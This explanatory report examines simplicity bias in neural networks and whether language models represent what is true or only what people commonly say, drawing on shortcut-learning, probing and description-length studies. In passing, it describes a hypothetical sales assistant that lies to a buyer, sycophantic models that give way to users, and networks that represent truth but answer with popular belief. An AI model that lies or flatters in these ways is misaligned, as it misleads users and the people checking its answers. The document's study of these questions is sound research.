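# Simplicity Bias and Whether Neural Networks Learn What Is True or What People Say

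## Two things a model can learn from what people write

Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained neural networks to fit data with simple functions when more complex ones would fit as well or better. It matters for language models, which are networks trained to predict text, because people write what they believe is true and are often wrong, sometimes all in the same way. A model that predicts their writing well might represent only what people say, or it might also represent what is true and how people come to report it correctly or incorrectly.

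One example is the false claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. Scientific American's *Is China's Great Wall Visible from Space?* reports that a 1932 *Ripley's Believe It or Not!* cartoon called the wall the only human work visible to the naked eye from the Moon, and that Chinese primary school textbooks long said it was visible from space. Alan Bean, who went to the Moon on Apollo 12, saw Earth as a mostly white sphere with some blue and yellow. "No man-made object is visible at this scale," he says in NASA's *China's Wall Less Great in View from Space* (2005). A few astronauts say they have seen the wall from low orbit in the right light, but that doesn't support the claim about the Moon. Suppose a network trains on thousands of documents that repeat the Moon claim and a handful that deny it. What must it represent to predict them?

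### Loss, features, latent variables and probes

During training, the network takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next word. The loss measures how bad the prediction was, and is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the word that actually came next. In bits, the loss is 1 for a probability of one half, about 0.15 for nine tenths, and about 6.6 for one hundredth. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the network's weights, the many numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower the average loss.

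This score doesn't depend on whether the text is true. If a document says "the Great Wall is visible from the Moon", the network that gave "Moon" the highest probability has the lowest loss on that word. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) call a false answer an imitative falsehood if it has high likelihood on the training text, and they note that better learning should make such answers more common. They wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58% of them, compared with 94% for a human participant, and the largest models in a family were generally the least truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. These results are for models from 2021, most of which had learned almost entirely by predicting text.

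A network lowers its loss by computing features, which are quantities that it derives from the input and passes on to later steps, such as "this text is in French" or "this author writes for children". Some features are latent variables, quantities that a model never observes but infers because they help to explain what it does observe, as a doctor infers an infection from a fever and a cough. The truth of a claim could be a latent variable. Documents contain only what people wrote about the claim, but its truth would explain why so many unconnected people agree. What people generally say about the claim could also be a latent variable.

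Researchers look for such variables with probes, small classifiers trained on a network's internal activity to test what information it contains. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) probed 11 models on the TruthfulQA questions, each paired with a correct and an incorrect answer. The probes scored between 0.80 and 0.97 on the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing would score 0.50.

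That is weaker evidence for a truth variable than it looks. A probe learns from labels that researchers supply, and *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that it may capture their labelling choices instead of anything the model represents. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) adds that a probe can pick up whatever correlates with truth, including how commonly people hold a belief. On a dataset of misconceptions, the correlation between popularity and truth could even be negative, so a probe might score well by giving low ratings to statements that sound like folklore. The transfer results of Cho and colleagues would be consistent with probes learning such correlates. Probes that they trained on a single dataset did little better than chance on others (0.39 to 0.66), and only training on several datasets at once raised the figure to 0.73 to 0.91.

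The loss cannot determine which internal model a network has learned, because several can fit the same data equally well. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) give an example in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*. They compare two yes-or-no questions: whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (it isn't; Harrisburg is) and whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is). In their idealised version, two thirds of respondents vote yes on each question with confidence 2/3, and one third vote no with confidence 5/6. The data are identical, but the right answers are opposite. The two cases differ in how people would have voted if the facts had been different, which the data do not record. Prelec and colleagues prove that no method can recover the truth from votes and confidences alone. Under their assumptions, it can be recovered if each person also predicts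 how others will vote. The result shows that a perfect fit to what people say does not prove that a model has told truth from popularity. It does not show that a language model could never do so, because ordinary text also contains measurements, arguments and remarks about what other people think.

### Three candidate models

Take a record of speakers, claims and responses, where each speaker either asserts or denies each claim. Three sorts of model could predict it.

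An assertion-only model predicts who says what, in effect using a separate entry for each pair of speaker and claim. Because it has no variable shared between speakers, seeing 900 speakers assert the Moon claim doesn't change its prediction for the 901st. Few people would expect a good language model to work this way throughout, but it is the natural baseline.

A consensus variable is a latent variable for what people generally say about a claim, whether or not the claim is true. A model then needs to learn only how often each speaker agrees with the consensus. Anthropologists have formalized this idea as cultural consensus theory, which *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) applies to language models. The method scores each respondent's "competence" by how well their answers agree with the group's, then estimates the consensus as a competence-weighted average of the answers. Neither step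 checks the answers against the facts, so if most of a group shares a mistake, the mistake becomes the consensus and the few who know better get low competence scores.

A truth-and-report model has one variable for whether a claim is true and a separate account of how people come to report it: who could check, who copied from whom, and who had a reason to mislead. McCoy and Prelec (2017), in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*, build a small model of this kind. Each respondent receives a private signal that depends on the actual state of the world, and votes accordingly. The model requires only that a signal for A be more common when A is true than when it is false, so the signal can still be common when A is false. Suppose 80% of people would receive the signal for A if A were true, and 70% would receive it if the alternative, B, were true. Most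 people would then vote for A in either case, and a 70% vote for A would be evidence for B. McCoy and Prelec observe that earlier statistical models of group judgment remained focused on deriving the consensus answer.

The table shows what each candidate predicts, assuming the training data includes the Ripley's cartoon and Bean's report but not the other speakers.

| Speaker and claim | Assertion-only model | Consensus variable | Truth-and-report model |
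|---|---|---|---|
| Ripley's cartoon: wall visible from the Moon | asserts | asserts | asserts |
| Alan Bean: wall visible from the Moon | denies | denies, as an exception | denies, because he looked |
| New schoolbook: Columbia is the capital of South Carolina | no informed prediction | asserts | asserts |
| New schoolbook: wall visible from the Moon | no informed prediction | asserts | asserts, probably copying |
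| New astronaut, looking from the Moon: wall visible from there | no informed prediction | asserts | denies |
| No speaker: is the wall visible from the Moon? | only some speaker's words to return | yes | no |

The candidates make the same predictions about speakers already in the data. The consensus variable and the truth-and-report model still make the same predictions about new schoolbooks, which resemble most of a language model's training text. Their predictions differ for the astronaut, whose circumstances make her report depend on the facts, and for the question with no speaker.

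A consensus model can predict even the astronaut's denial if it learns one consensus for the general public and another for people who have been to the Moon. It will also need separate ones for people who use telescopes and people who use radar, each learned from what those people say. With enough of these additions, it can match the truth-and-report model on any record of assertions, so the choice between the two models depends partly on how many additions the learner's simplicity bias allows.

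### How truth collapses into assertion

Collapse of truth into assertion is the failure in which a model asked what is true answers with what people say. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that "collapses into imitation of what humans say". The paper's Scientist AI proposal is meant to prevent this. But very different networks can give the same wrong answer about the wall, and a remedy that works on one may not work on another.

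The network may have no truth variable at all, a case this report calls collapse by absence. A model of this kind gives the usual answer about the wall because it contains no other, so rephrasing the question won't help. Results like those of Lin and colleagues cannot establish absence because they measure only a model's outputs, which would look the same if the network represented the truth but did not use it.

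That other possibility is collapse by disuse, in which the truth variable exists but the answer does not depend on it. Cho and colleagues open with the example of a model asserting that the capital of Australia is Sydney. On questions involving misconceptions, their probes separated right answers from wrong ones far better than measures based on the models' outputs, such as the probability a model gives to its own answer being true. This advantage disappeared on ordinary questions. Disuse would look roughly like this, subject to the doubts about probes above. The human simulator, a hypothetical system that answers as a human observer would even though the network behind it represents more, would also be a case of disuse.

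Role-play gives a more controlled demonstration. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, play 15 historical characters, including Darwin. They then tested false claims that the character would have accepted, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. After fine-tuning on 300 in-character exchanges per character, the model took on the role almost perfectly. Yet these claims' scores on a truth probe rose by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one, and the model stood by only 14% of them when challenged. The direction of a second probe, for what the character's era believed, was almost exactly at right angles to the truth probe's (a cosine of −0.003). Playing a character on request is not a failure, but the experiment suggests that a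 model's assertions can change while its representation of truth barely changes, as disuse requires. Sturgeon and colleagues caution that their probes may track how likely or coherent a statement is.

Collapse by relabelling is probably the hardest to catch. The network has a variable that its engineers label "true", and its answers do depend on that variable, but the variable has come to mean "generally said". The Dawid–Skene model of the 1970s, a standard statistical method for combining answers from many annotators, gives a clear example. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains that the model treats the true label as a latent variable and assumes that, given the truth, annotators' responses are independent of one another. Suppose nine textbooks assert the Moon claim, two moonwalkers deny it, and every source is right 80% of the time. From even odds, each assertion multiplies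 the odds in favour of the claim by four and each denial divides them by four, which gives 4⁷, or about 16,000 to one in favour. If all nine textbooks copied the same cartoon, they should count as one source, and the odds become four to one against. Both calculations contain a variable called "truth", but in the first it holds the consensus, because the independence assumption does not allow for a shared error, a mistake that many speakers make together.

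The label would not reveal the change. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) gives arguments against such a drift in the variables of his own design but concedes that he cannot completely rule it out. Detecting it requires claims for which the truth differs from what people commonly say, and someone who knows the truth about those claims.

Some better-known failures produce similar false answers. GPT-3 gave 14812 as the product of 1241 and 123, when the correct answer is 152,643. This is a hallucination in the broad sense, but the model wasn't repeating what people say, since no group of people believes the answer is 14812. A sycophantic model agrees with whoever is using it. It denies that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon until a user insists that it is, and it would give way just as readily to a user whose opinion nobody else shares.

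Lying is closer to collapse, but the definitions in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) help distinguish them. The paper counts an answer as truthful if it matches the facts, and as honest if it is the one the agent itself considers most probable. A sales assistant that rates a car as probably faulty but, to make the sale, tells the buyer it is sound is lying. A network with only a consensus variable is honest but not truthful when it repeats the myth about the wall, so training it to be more honest would change nothing. Disuse fails the honesty test, but involves no aim to mislead. A gap between probe and output need not mean lying or disuse. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) found that in many cases probes outperformed model outputs only because they were better calibrated on uncertain answers.

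### The question

When the candidates predict the same documents equally well, they have the same loss, so something else about training must determine which one the model learns. Simplicity bias is an obvious possibility. A learner biased toward simple solutions could reach the list of assertions, the consensus variable, or the truth with an account of how people report it. There are intuitive reasons to expect either of the last two, since a consensus variable already predicts most speakers, while a single fact about the world can explain what many different kinds of speaker say.

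Someone who asks a model whether a drug is safe wants the model's own estimate of the truth, and could find the popular answer more easily elsewhere. If the model represents only the popular answer, it will repeat the mistakes that people share, which are the ones the people checking it are least likely to notice.

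## Which features neural networks learn when several would do

Most of what researchers know about which of several equally good fits a network learns comes from experiments on images and strings of bits. An experimenter can train a network on data where two features both give the right answer, then test it on data where they give different answers to see which one it uses. It usually uses the simpler one, a tendency called simplicity bias. This bias helps if the simpler feature still predicts the right answer when conditions change. A feature that works in training but fails under new conditions is called a shortcut, and relying on it is called shortcut learning.

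### Shortcuts

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Every star in the training set was in the top right or bottom left of its picture, and every moon was in the top left or bottom right. A network could sort the pictures by shape, by location, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance when the stars and moons were in other places, so it had learned location.

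For a network that receives pixels, "top right or bottom left" is a simpler rule than "has points", even though it sounds more complicated. To apply the location rule, the network only has to add up the brightness of two quarters of the picture and subtract the brightness of the other two, while recognising a star's points anywhere in the picture takes several steps. So a rule's simplicity depends partly on the form of the input and the design of the network. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere in a picture, could not have taken this shortcut.

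Their paper also describes cases from real applications. Image classifiers that recognised cows on grass failed on cows at the beach. BERT, a language model from Google, beat chance at picking the correct line of argument by relying on words such as "not", and fell to chance once researchers removed those cues from the dataset. A pneumonia classifier did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data and surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned little about the patients and relied on the pneumonia rate of each hospital, which it recognised from features such as a metal token on the scan.

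Geirhos and colleagues classify decision rules by how well they generalize. Many rules fit the training data, fewer also work on new examples drawn in the same way, and fewer still work when the examples change systematically. A shortcut works on new examples drawn in the same way but fails on changed ones, so the standard practice of testing on a random held-out part of the dataset cannot expose it. A consensus variable would likewise work on new schoolbooks but fail on the astronaut case.

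### What "simple" can mean

Calling the location rule simple explains little without a way to measure simplicity. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, lists seven definitions from earlier work and reports that the field has no consensus. Four senses of simplicity matter for whether networks learn what is true or what people say.

The most abstract kind of simplicity is having a short description. A function is simple in this sense if a short program can compute it, and the length of the shortest such program is its Kolmogorov complexity. No procedure can compute that length for every function, so researchers estimate it by listing the function's outputs and measuring how well a standard compressor shrinks the list.

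Neural networks tend to fit slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones, which researchers call spectral bias. They also tend to learn averages in the data first, then correlations between pairs of quantities, then more intricate dependencies, which is called distributional simplicity bias. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training dynamics, distinguishes these two biases. It also raises the possibility that networks are really biased towards patterns that occur very often in training data, and that most of these are simple because of nature or how we collect data.

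*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between a feature's availability, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input and use it, and its predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the right answer. A large object in a picture is more available than a small one, regardless of how well either predicts the label.

A feature can also have a simple decision boundary, the surface that separates one answer from the other. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measure this simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces the boundary needs to classify as accurately as the feature allows.

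These senses often agree, but they can differ widely for a parity rule. In one such rule, the answer is "odd" or "even" according to the number of ones in ten chosen positions of a 20-bit string. The rule is very simple by description length, because stating it takes one sentence plus 20 bits to mark the chosen positions, whereas a full table of its answers would have over a million entries. Yet it is a standard hard case for networks trained by gradient descent, the usual optimisation procedure. No group of fewer than ten bits correlates with the answer, so a network that has found nine of the positions predicts no better than one that has found none. Theorists have proved that any learner working from statistical averages of the data needs exponentially many averages to learn the worst parities.

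Paren expects the measures to correlate highly outside such carefully constructed functions, since they all reflect how much information is needed to describe a function. That may well be right for objects in photographs. It is less obvious for the truth of a claim, which takes few bits to state but may take a lot of inference to work out.

### The founding experiments

Some of the evidence comes from untrained networks. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, built a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units each and one binary output. Seven bits have 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions from inputs to output. They drew the network's weights at random, up to ten billion times, and counted how often each function appeared. Some appeared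 many times, though almost certainly none would have appeared even twice if all functions were equally likely. From these counts they estimated that the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. Every function with a high probability had a short description.

They connect this result to a bound from algorithmic information theory. If K(f) is the approximate description length of a function f, the probability of drawing f at random is at most 2^(−aK(f) + b), where a and b depend on the network's design but not on f. Each extra bit of description lowers this bound by a constant factor. Simple functions therefore take up most of the space of possible weights, and a training procedure that stops at the first good fit will probably stop at a simple one, provided it samples good fits roughly in proportion to the space they occupy. Other measures of complexity, such as the size of the smallest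 logical formula for the function, also tracked probability, though they differed in which functions they counted as regular.

Shah and colleagues found a much stronger effect when they trained networks on data with planted features. Each picture in one of their datasets had a handwritten digit on top and a photograph below. Zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks, so either half was enough to identify the class. After training networks on 50,000 such pictures, they shuffled one half among the test pictures so that it no longer indicated the class. Shuffling the photographs did not affect accuracy, but shuffling the digits reduced it to chance. This happened with four standard image networks, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could distinguish the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

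They repeated the test with artificial data. One feature needed a single straight cut to separate the classes, and the others needed several because the classes alternated in bands. When the data had one simple feature and 249 banded ones, all perfectly predictive, the networks used only the simple one. In another version, the simple feature was right 95% of the time, and each banded feature, now with seven bands, was always right. Six small networks scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on new data, and scrambling the banded features showed that the networks had ignored them. When the simple feature was removed, the same kinds of network learned the banded features and reached 100%.

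This early result is the most worrying one for anyone who hopes networks will represent truth, because what people generally say is also a feature that is right most of the time. But the data were built to show the effect. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that such demonstrations used semi-synthetic datasets because there was no general and rigorous definition of a feature. Bands are also hard for gradient descent to learn, and it fails altogether when there are enough of them.

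Hermann and colleagues showed that a network can rely too much on a shortcut even when both the shortcut and the core feature have straight boundaries. They generated each example from two hidden numbers, one for each feature, and mixed both into a 100-dimensional input. The sign of the core number matched the label 90% of the time, and the sign of the shortcut number matched it at most that often. The two features also had equally short descriptions. The experimenters varied only the amplification, multiplying the shortcut's contribution to the input by up to about 64. They then compared each trained network with the statistically optimal classifier for the same data and measured the network's excess reliance on the shortcut, which they called shortcut bias, on a scale from −1 to 1.

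When the two features predicted the label equally well, networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they did so even when it was the less accurate predictor, for example when it predicted the label 85% of the time and the other feature 90%. Linear models showed almost none of this bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it, and extra layers made it worse. The effect also appeared in ResNet-18, a common image network, which relied on the colour of the larger shape in pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square. Description length and boundary shape cannot explain these results, because they were the same for both features.

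### Does the bias do any good, and where does it come from?

If simplicity bias explains why networks generalise, weakening it should make them generalise worse. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* They used networks of tanh units, which squash their input into a range between −1 and 1, because the simplicity bias of such networks fades as the random starting weights get larger. They trained the networks on 64 of the 128 possible seven-bit inputs and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set perfectly, and a learner that picks among them at random scores at chance on the test inputs. When the target function was simple, networks with small starting weights did well and networks with large ones did much worse. Both did poorly on very complex targets.

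The number of functions with description length K grows roughly as 2ᴷ, so complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones. If the probability of each function falls roughly as 2⁻ᴷ, the two effects cancel, and the network is about as likely to start at one level of complexity as at another. The training data can then determine how complex the learned function is. In the networks with large starting weights, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but that was not enough to offset the greater number of complex functions. Those networks typically ended on functions more complex than the target, while the function that the strongly biased networks found most often was typically simpler than the target. So a network with a useful simplicity bias may still fail to learn part of what generated the data.

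Whether a network has such a bias depends on its components. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) measured the complexity of untrained networks with random weights and found that ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero, give low complexity at any depth or weight size. So do residual connections, which let a signal skip a layer. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signal, stops large weights from raising complexity. Complexity rises with depth in networks that use sine or tanh units, or that multiply internal signals together, as attention layers do. Adding more units per layer makes no difference. Untrained transformers, the design behind today's language models, also produce simple sequences, and changing their components alters how simple those sequences are.

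In a follow-up, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tuned the bias by letting each dataset shape the network's activation function, the nonlinear step inside each unit. For image classification, the learned functions closely resembled those already in common use and hardly improved accuracy. On 16 tabular datasets, a type of data on which neural networks often perform worse than decision trees, the new functions closed the gap by allowing more complex solutions. When a dataset contained a shortcut, networks with different activation functions learned different features of the same images. Which of two features a network learns when both fit the data can therefore depend on an activation function that engineers chose for unrelated reasons.

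The same approach gives mixed results for transformers. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found modified versions that learned tasks such as four-digit addition two to three times as fast, but each modification helped little beyond its own task. For English text and computer code, the gains were small but carried over between datasets. The paper concludes that standard transformers suit natural language better than code and are poorly equipped for algorithms. This suggests that the transformer's biases match the patterns of written language well, but it doesn't show whether they also match the facts being written about.

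### Features that a network has but does not use

Shah and colleagues measured which feature their networks' answers depended on. A network could still compute the other feature without using it, so their results could be cases of what the previous section called absence or disuse.

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found that neural networks often learn features they don't use. They used Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. In the standard version, only 240 of the 4,795 training pictures show a bird on the wrong background. The networks had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Kirichenko and colleagues scored each network by its worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the combination of bird and background it classified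 least well.

| Training pictures with matching background | Worst group, normal test pictures | Worst group, birds on plain grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

The background misled the networks badly, but when it was removed they recognised birds almost as well as a network that had trained on birds without backgrounds (95.5%). They had learned both features, but the last layer, which turns features into an answer, gave too much weight to the background. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore froze everything except the last layer and retrained that layer on a small set of pictures in which background and bird were unrelated. This matched or beat much more complex methods on the standard tests.

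The earlier training on ImageNet, which contains many birds, might explain this result, so they also trained networks from scratch on two-part pictures like those of Shah and colleagues. When the simple digit on top predicted the class perfectly in training, the networks got every picture in the worst group wrong. A probe could still recover the harder lower half with high accuracy when that half showed another digit or an item of clothing, but not when it showed cars and trucks, the pairing that Shah and colleagues had used. When the top digit failed to predict the class in just 1% of the training pictures, the probe recovered the harder feature in every version, including cars and trucks.

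So extreme simplicity bias seems to require that two features predict the labels equally well, that one be much harder to learn than the other, or both. A few examples on which the shortcut fails are enough for a network to learn the better feature, though not always enough for it to use that feature. Someone must supply those examples with correct labels. This is easy for birds on the wrong background, but for common misconceptions it is as hard as detecting collapse by relabelling.

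A harder feature may also be more difficult to detect in a network's activity. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that computed an easy feature and a hard one, both without error on new data. The easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variation in activity in its last hidden layer, and the hard one for about 5%. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), which reports the original experiments, shows that this gap also depends on how often each feature appears in the data and which is learned first. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. If truth is harder to compute than popularity, methods that look for the largest patterns in a language model's activity could find popularity and miss truth, even in a model that uses both. A probe trained on labels is less likely to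 miss truth for this reason, since it can detect a weak signal, but it has the problems with correlated features described earlier.

### Transformers and noisy data

Human writing is full of errors, so it matters how a simplicity bias handles noise. Recent work on transformers measures simplicity by sensitivity, the average number of input bits that would each change the output if flipped alone. A rule that always gives the same answer has a sensitivity of zero, while the parity of ten bits has a sensitivity of ten, the highest possible for a rule that uses ten bits.

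Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, trained networks on strings in which random bits had been flipped, with labels computed from the original strings, and then tested them on clean strings. Transformers performed well when the label was the majority vote of a few bits. At modest noise levels, the median transformer beat the best of 300 LSTMs, an older kind of sequence network with less bias towards simple functions. But transformers usually learned the wrong function when the label was a randomly chosen function of a few bits, even though their accuracy on noisy data was close to the best possible.

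A small example shows how both can be true. Suppose the correct answer is 1 only when three bits are all 1, and noise flips each bit a quarter of the time. When the noisy string is 111, the chance that the original was also 111 is 0.75³, or about 42%, so the best guess is 0, as it is for every other string. "Always answer 0" is therefore the most accurate rule on the noisy data and is simpler than the correct rule, even though it is wrong about 111. Peters and colleagues argue that for random functions the best rule on noisy data is typically less sensitive than the true rule, so nothing would move a learner biased towards low sensitivity from the former to the latter.

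Readers of other people's reports are in a loosely comparable position, since they see the world only through a noisy channel. But the noise in these experiments affects each bit independently, while people copy one another's mistakes. A language model also outputs probabilities, which can preserve a distinction that a single best guess loses, such as 42% for 111 against 14% or less for anything else.

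In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) give reasons to expect that more data moves a learner from simple shortcuts to more predictive features (discussed in the next section). But in practice, training time is also limited. Paren trained small transformers and plain layered networks on parity rules of varying length. The transformers handled noisy labels better but had trouble with long parities, however predictive, while the plain networks kept improving with more data. Within a fixed number of training steps, giving a transformer more distinct examples could even lower its final accuracy, because it learned more slowly. Allowing more steps reduced this effect but didn't remove it. The two designs differed in size by a factor of about 35 and in several training settings, so the experiment doesn't isolate attention as the cause. It does show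 that a transformer can fail to learn a fully predictive feature even when the data contains plenty of evidence for it.

### Language models

The sense of simplicity that applies most directly to text is what a network learns early. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that language models early in training approximate the frequencies of short word sequences well and learn more complex structure later. According to *Position*, their predictions follow the frequencies of single words very early, and a part of the network that handles pairs of words forms soon after. A model at this stage could complete "the Great Wall is visible from the" with "Moon" before it had any variable for what people believe, let alone for what is true.

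Later in training, the number of alternative features grows. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) points out that a model can often predict the same example from specific phrases, sentence templates, style, topic or shallow meaning, and argues that a low loss shows only that the model has found the easiest of these features. The paper proposes training a small model briefly, noting which examples it learns early, and giving the rest more weight when training the full model.

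Large models take such shortcuts too. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that they rely on accidental links between a sentence's grammatical form and its subject area, and do worse when a familiar form appears in an unfamiliar area. Its results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 are tentative, since nobody outside the companies knows whether those models trained on the dataset that contains the links. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) reports that spurious correlations also undermine methods that detect hallucinations using a model's confidence, its consistency, or probes of its internal activity.

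Pretraining, however, changes which features are easy to learn. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) took 13 versions of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, pretrained on different amounts of text, and fine-tuned them on examples that could be classified by either a surface feature of the sentence or a grammatical one. The study then added a few examples that only the grammatical feature classified correctly. The more text a model had been pretrained on, the fewer of these it needed before it generalised by grammar. Models with less pretraining needed such examples to make up roughly 0.3% to 1% of the data.

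Prompts give similar results. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) tested GPT-3 models on prompts whose labelled examples fit two rules at once. Both the original model and a version trained to follow instructions sorted sentences by sentiment in preference to length or the presence of a word such as "food". Sentiment is easy for a model to use if it has been trained on a great deal of text, because it already computes sentiment, even though a rule for finding the word "food" in raw text is far shorter than any definition of a favourable review. On tasks with pairs of sentences, the original model tended to go by shared words and the instruction-trained one by meaning.

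Fine-tuning seems to use features that pretraining has made easy to extract. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) builds on an earlier finding that a feature's influence on a fine-tuned model can be predicted from how easy it is to extract after pretraining and how much evidence the fine-tuning data gives for it. If pretraining leaves a language model with an easily extracted truth variable or consensus variable, later training may readily pick it up.

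### From birds to assertions

A simplicity bias alone doesn't show that a network will learn what is popular rather than what is true. That would follow only if popularity were simpler than truth in the same sense of "simple" that drives what networks learn, and the four senses don't rank features the same way.

Language models learn frequent patterns first, and common claims are frequent word sequences, so order of learning favours what people say over what is true. Availability probably does too, at least early in training, because the text contains what people say and the truth has to be inferred. That advantage could shrink as the model learns to follow arguments and to recognise who is in a position to know. The shape of the decision boundary is of little use here because it depends on the space in which the boundary is drawn, and a language model's internal space is itself a product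 of training. Description length might favour the truth, if one fact about the wall can replace a list of what schoolbooks, tourists and astronauts each say about it. But parity shows that training can fail to find a solution even when it has a short description.

Language models also have a different task from image classifiers. A classifier predicts one label, and Geirhos and colleagues observe that the usual loss function encourages it to stop learning once a simple predictor works. A language model has to predict every word of every document, including reports from people whose circumstances make them depart from the common view. Popularity and truth are therefore not perfectly correlated in text, so the situation looks more like Waterbirds, with its 240 exceptions, than like the perfectly correlated features of Shah and colleagues. This comparison suggests that a model will represent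 the truth, at least where the exceptions are informative, but will often answer without using it.

The comparison fails in one important way, because the labels in Waterbirds always named the actual bird. Every exception to the background rule was therefore evidence for using the bird instead. The label on a document about the wall is, in effect, whatever its writer said, so a truth variable lowers the loss only where it helps predict who will assert a claim and who will deny it. How often that happens, and whether the gain outweighs the added complexity of the variable, depends on the mix of speakers in the data.

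## What it costs to represent assertions, consensus and truth

A truth variable makes a model more complicated, but it may also make some documents easier to predict. The minimum description length principle measures both effects in bits. A model's description length is the number of bits needed to state the model plus the number needed to state the data using the model, and the principle is to choose the model with the lowest total. We can compare the three candidate models of what people assert this way, provided that description length roughly determines which model a network learns.

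### The two-part code

Suppose a sender has to transmit a list of answers to a receiver who already has the questions. In a two-part code, the sender first transmits a model, then the answers, encoded using the model's predictions. An answer to which the model gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits, the same quantity as the training loss, so expected answers take fewer bits than surprising ones. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) explains that a pattern that recurs throughout the data goes into the model once, so the code for the data does not have to repeat it.

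Some of the bits in the second part are unavoidable, because no model can predict a fair coin. They are the same for every model, so a comparison can leave them out:

total cost = L(model) + N × (average excess bits per example)

Each model's total is L(model) + N × excess, where L(model) is the number of bits needed to state the model, N is the number of examples, and the excess is how many more bits per example the model uses than the best possible predictor. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to state and has an excess of half a bit per example, while a better rule takes 1,100 bits and has no excess. The better rule's total is always 1,100 bits, while the shortcut's is 350 bits with 500 examples and 2,600 bits with 5,000. The two totals are equal at 2,000 examples, which is the 1,000 extra bits needed to state the better rule divided by half a bit per example.

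Marty and colleagues use this formula to predict which feature a network will learn from a given amount of data. They tested it on a modified version of Colored MNIST, a dataset of coloured handwritten digits. The task was to say whether a digit was 5 or higher. In the first version, the digit's shape always gave the right answer and its colour gave it 75% of the time. Colour is quick to learn, but relying on it wastes about 0.81 bits per picture. As predicted, networks trained on few pictures used colour, and those trained on many used shape.

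In the second version, more data had the opposite effect. The labels disagreed with the digit 15% of the time, so a network relying on shape could be right at most 85% of the time. The pictures came from two equally common groups with opposite colour codes, which made colour useless on its own. But a watermark, a strip of pixels at the edge of each picture, revealed the group, and the group and colour together determined the label exactly. To use colour this way, a network had to memorise 100 watermark patterns. Networks relied on shape at intermediate dataset sizes and switched to the watermarks at large ones, even though the watermarks would be useless on pictures from a new source. A dataset with both kinds of distraction could therefore favour the robust feature only within a range of sizes. Below that range there would be too little data to rule out the shortcut, and above it there would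 be enough to justify memorising the watermarks.

To measure L(model), they trained fresh networks on data in which only one feature was informative, and added up the excess loss before each network converged. By this measure, a feature is simple if a network needs few examples to learn it. They then varied the noise and the number of watermarks, and found a correlation of 0.976 between the predicted crossover and the dataset size at which networks actually changed features. Networks switched at smaller dataset sizes when the colours were noisier, and at larger ones when there were more watermarks. The switch was gradual, though, while the formula predicts a sudden change.

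This is good evidence that the trade-off is real, at least for small networks and features that are easy to separate. It is weaker evidence about description length in the ordinary sense, because each feature's description length was measured by training the same kind of network whose behaviour it was meant to predict. The experiment shows that how easily a network learns a feature on its own predicts when it will choose that feature over another. Marty and colleagues also point out that pretraining should reduce these description lengths, since a pretrained network has already learned much of the structure it needs. That fits the earlier results for RoBERTa.

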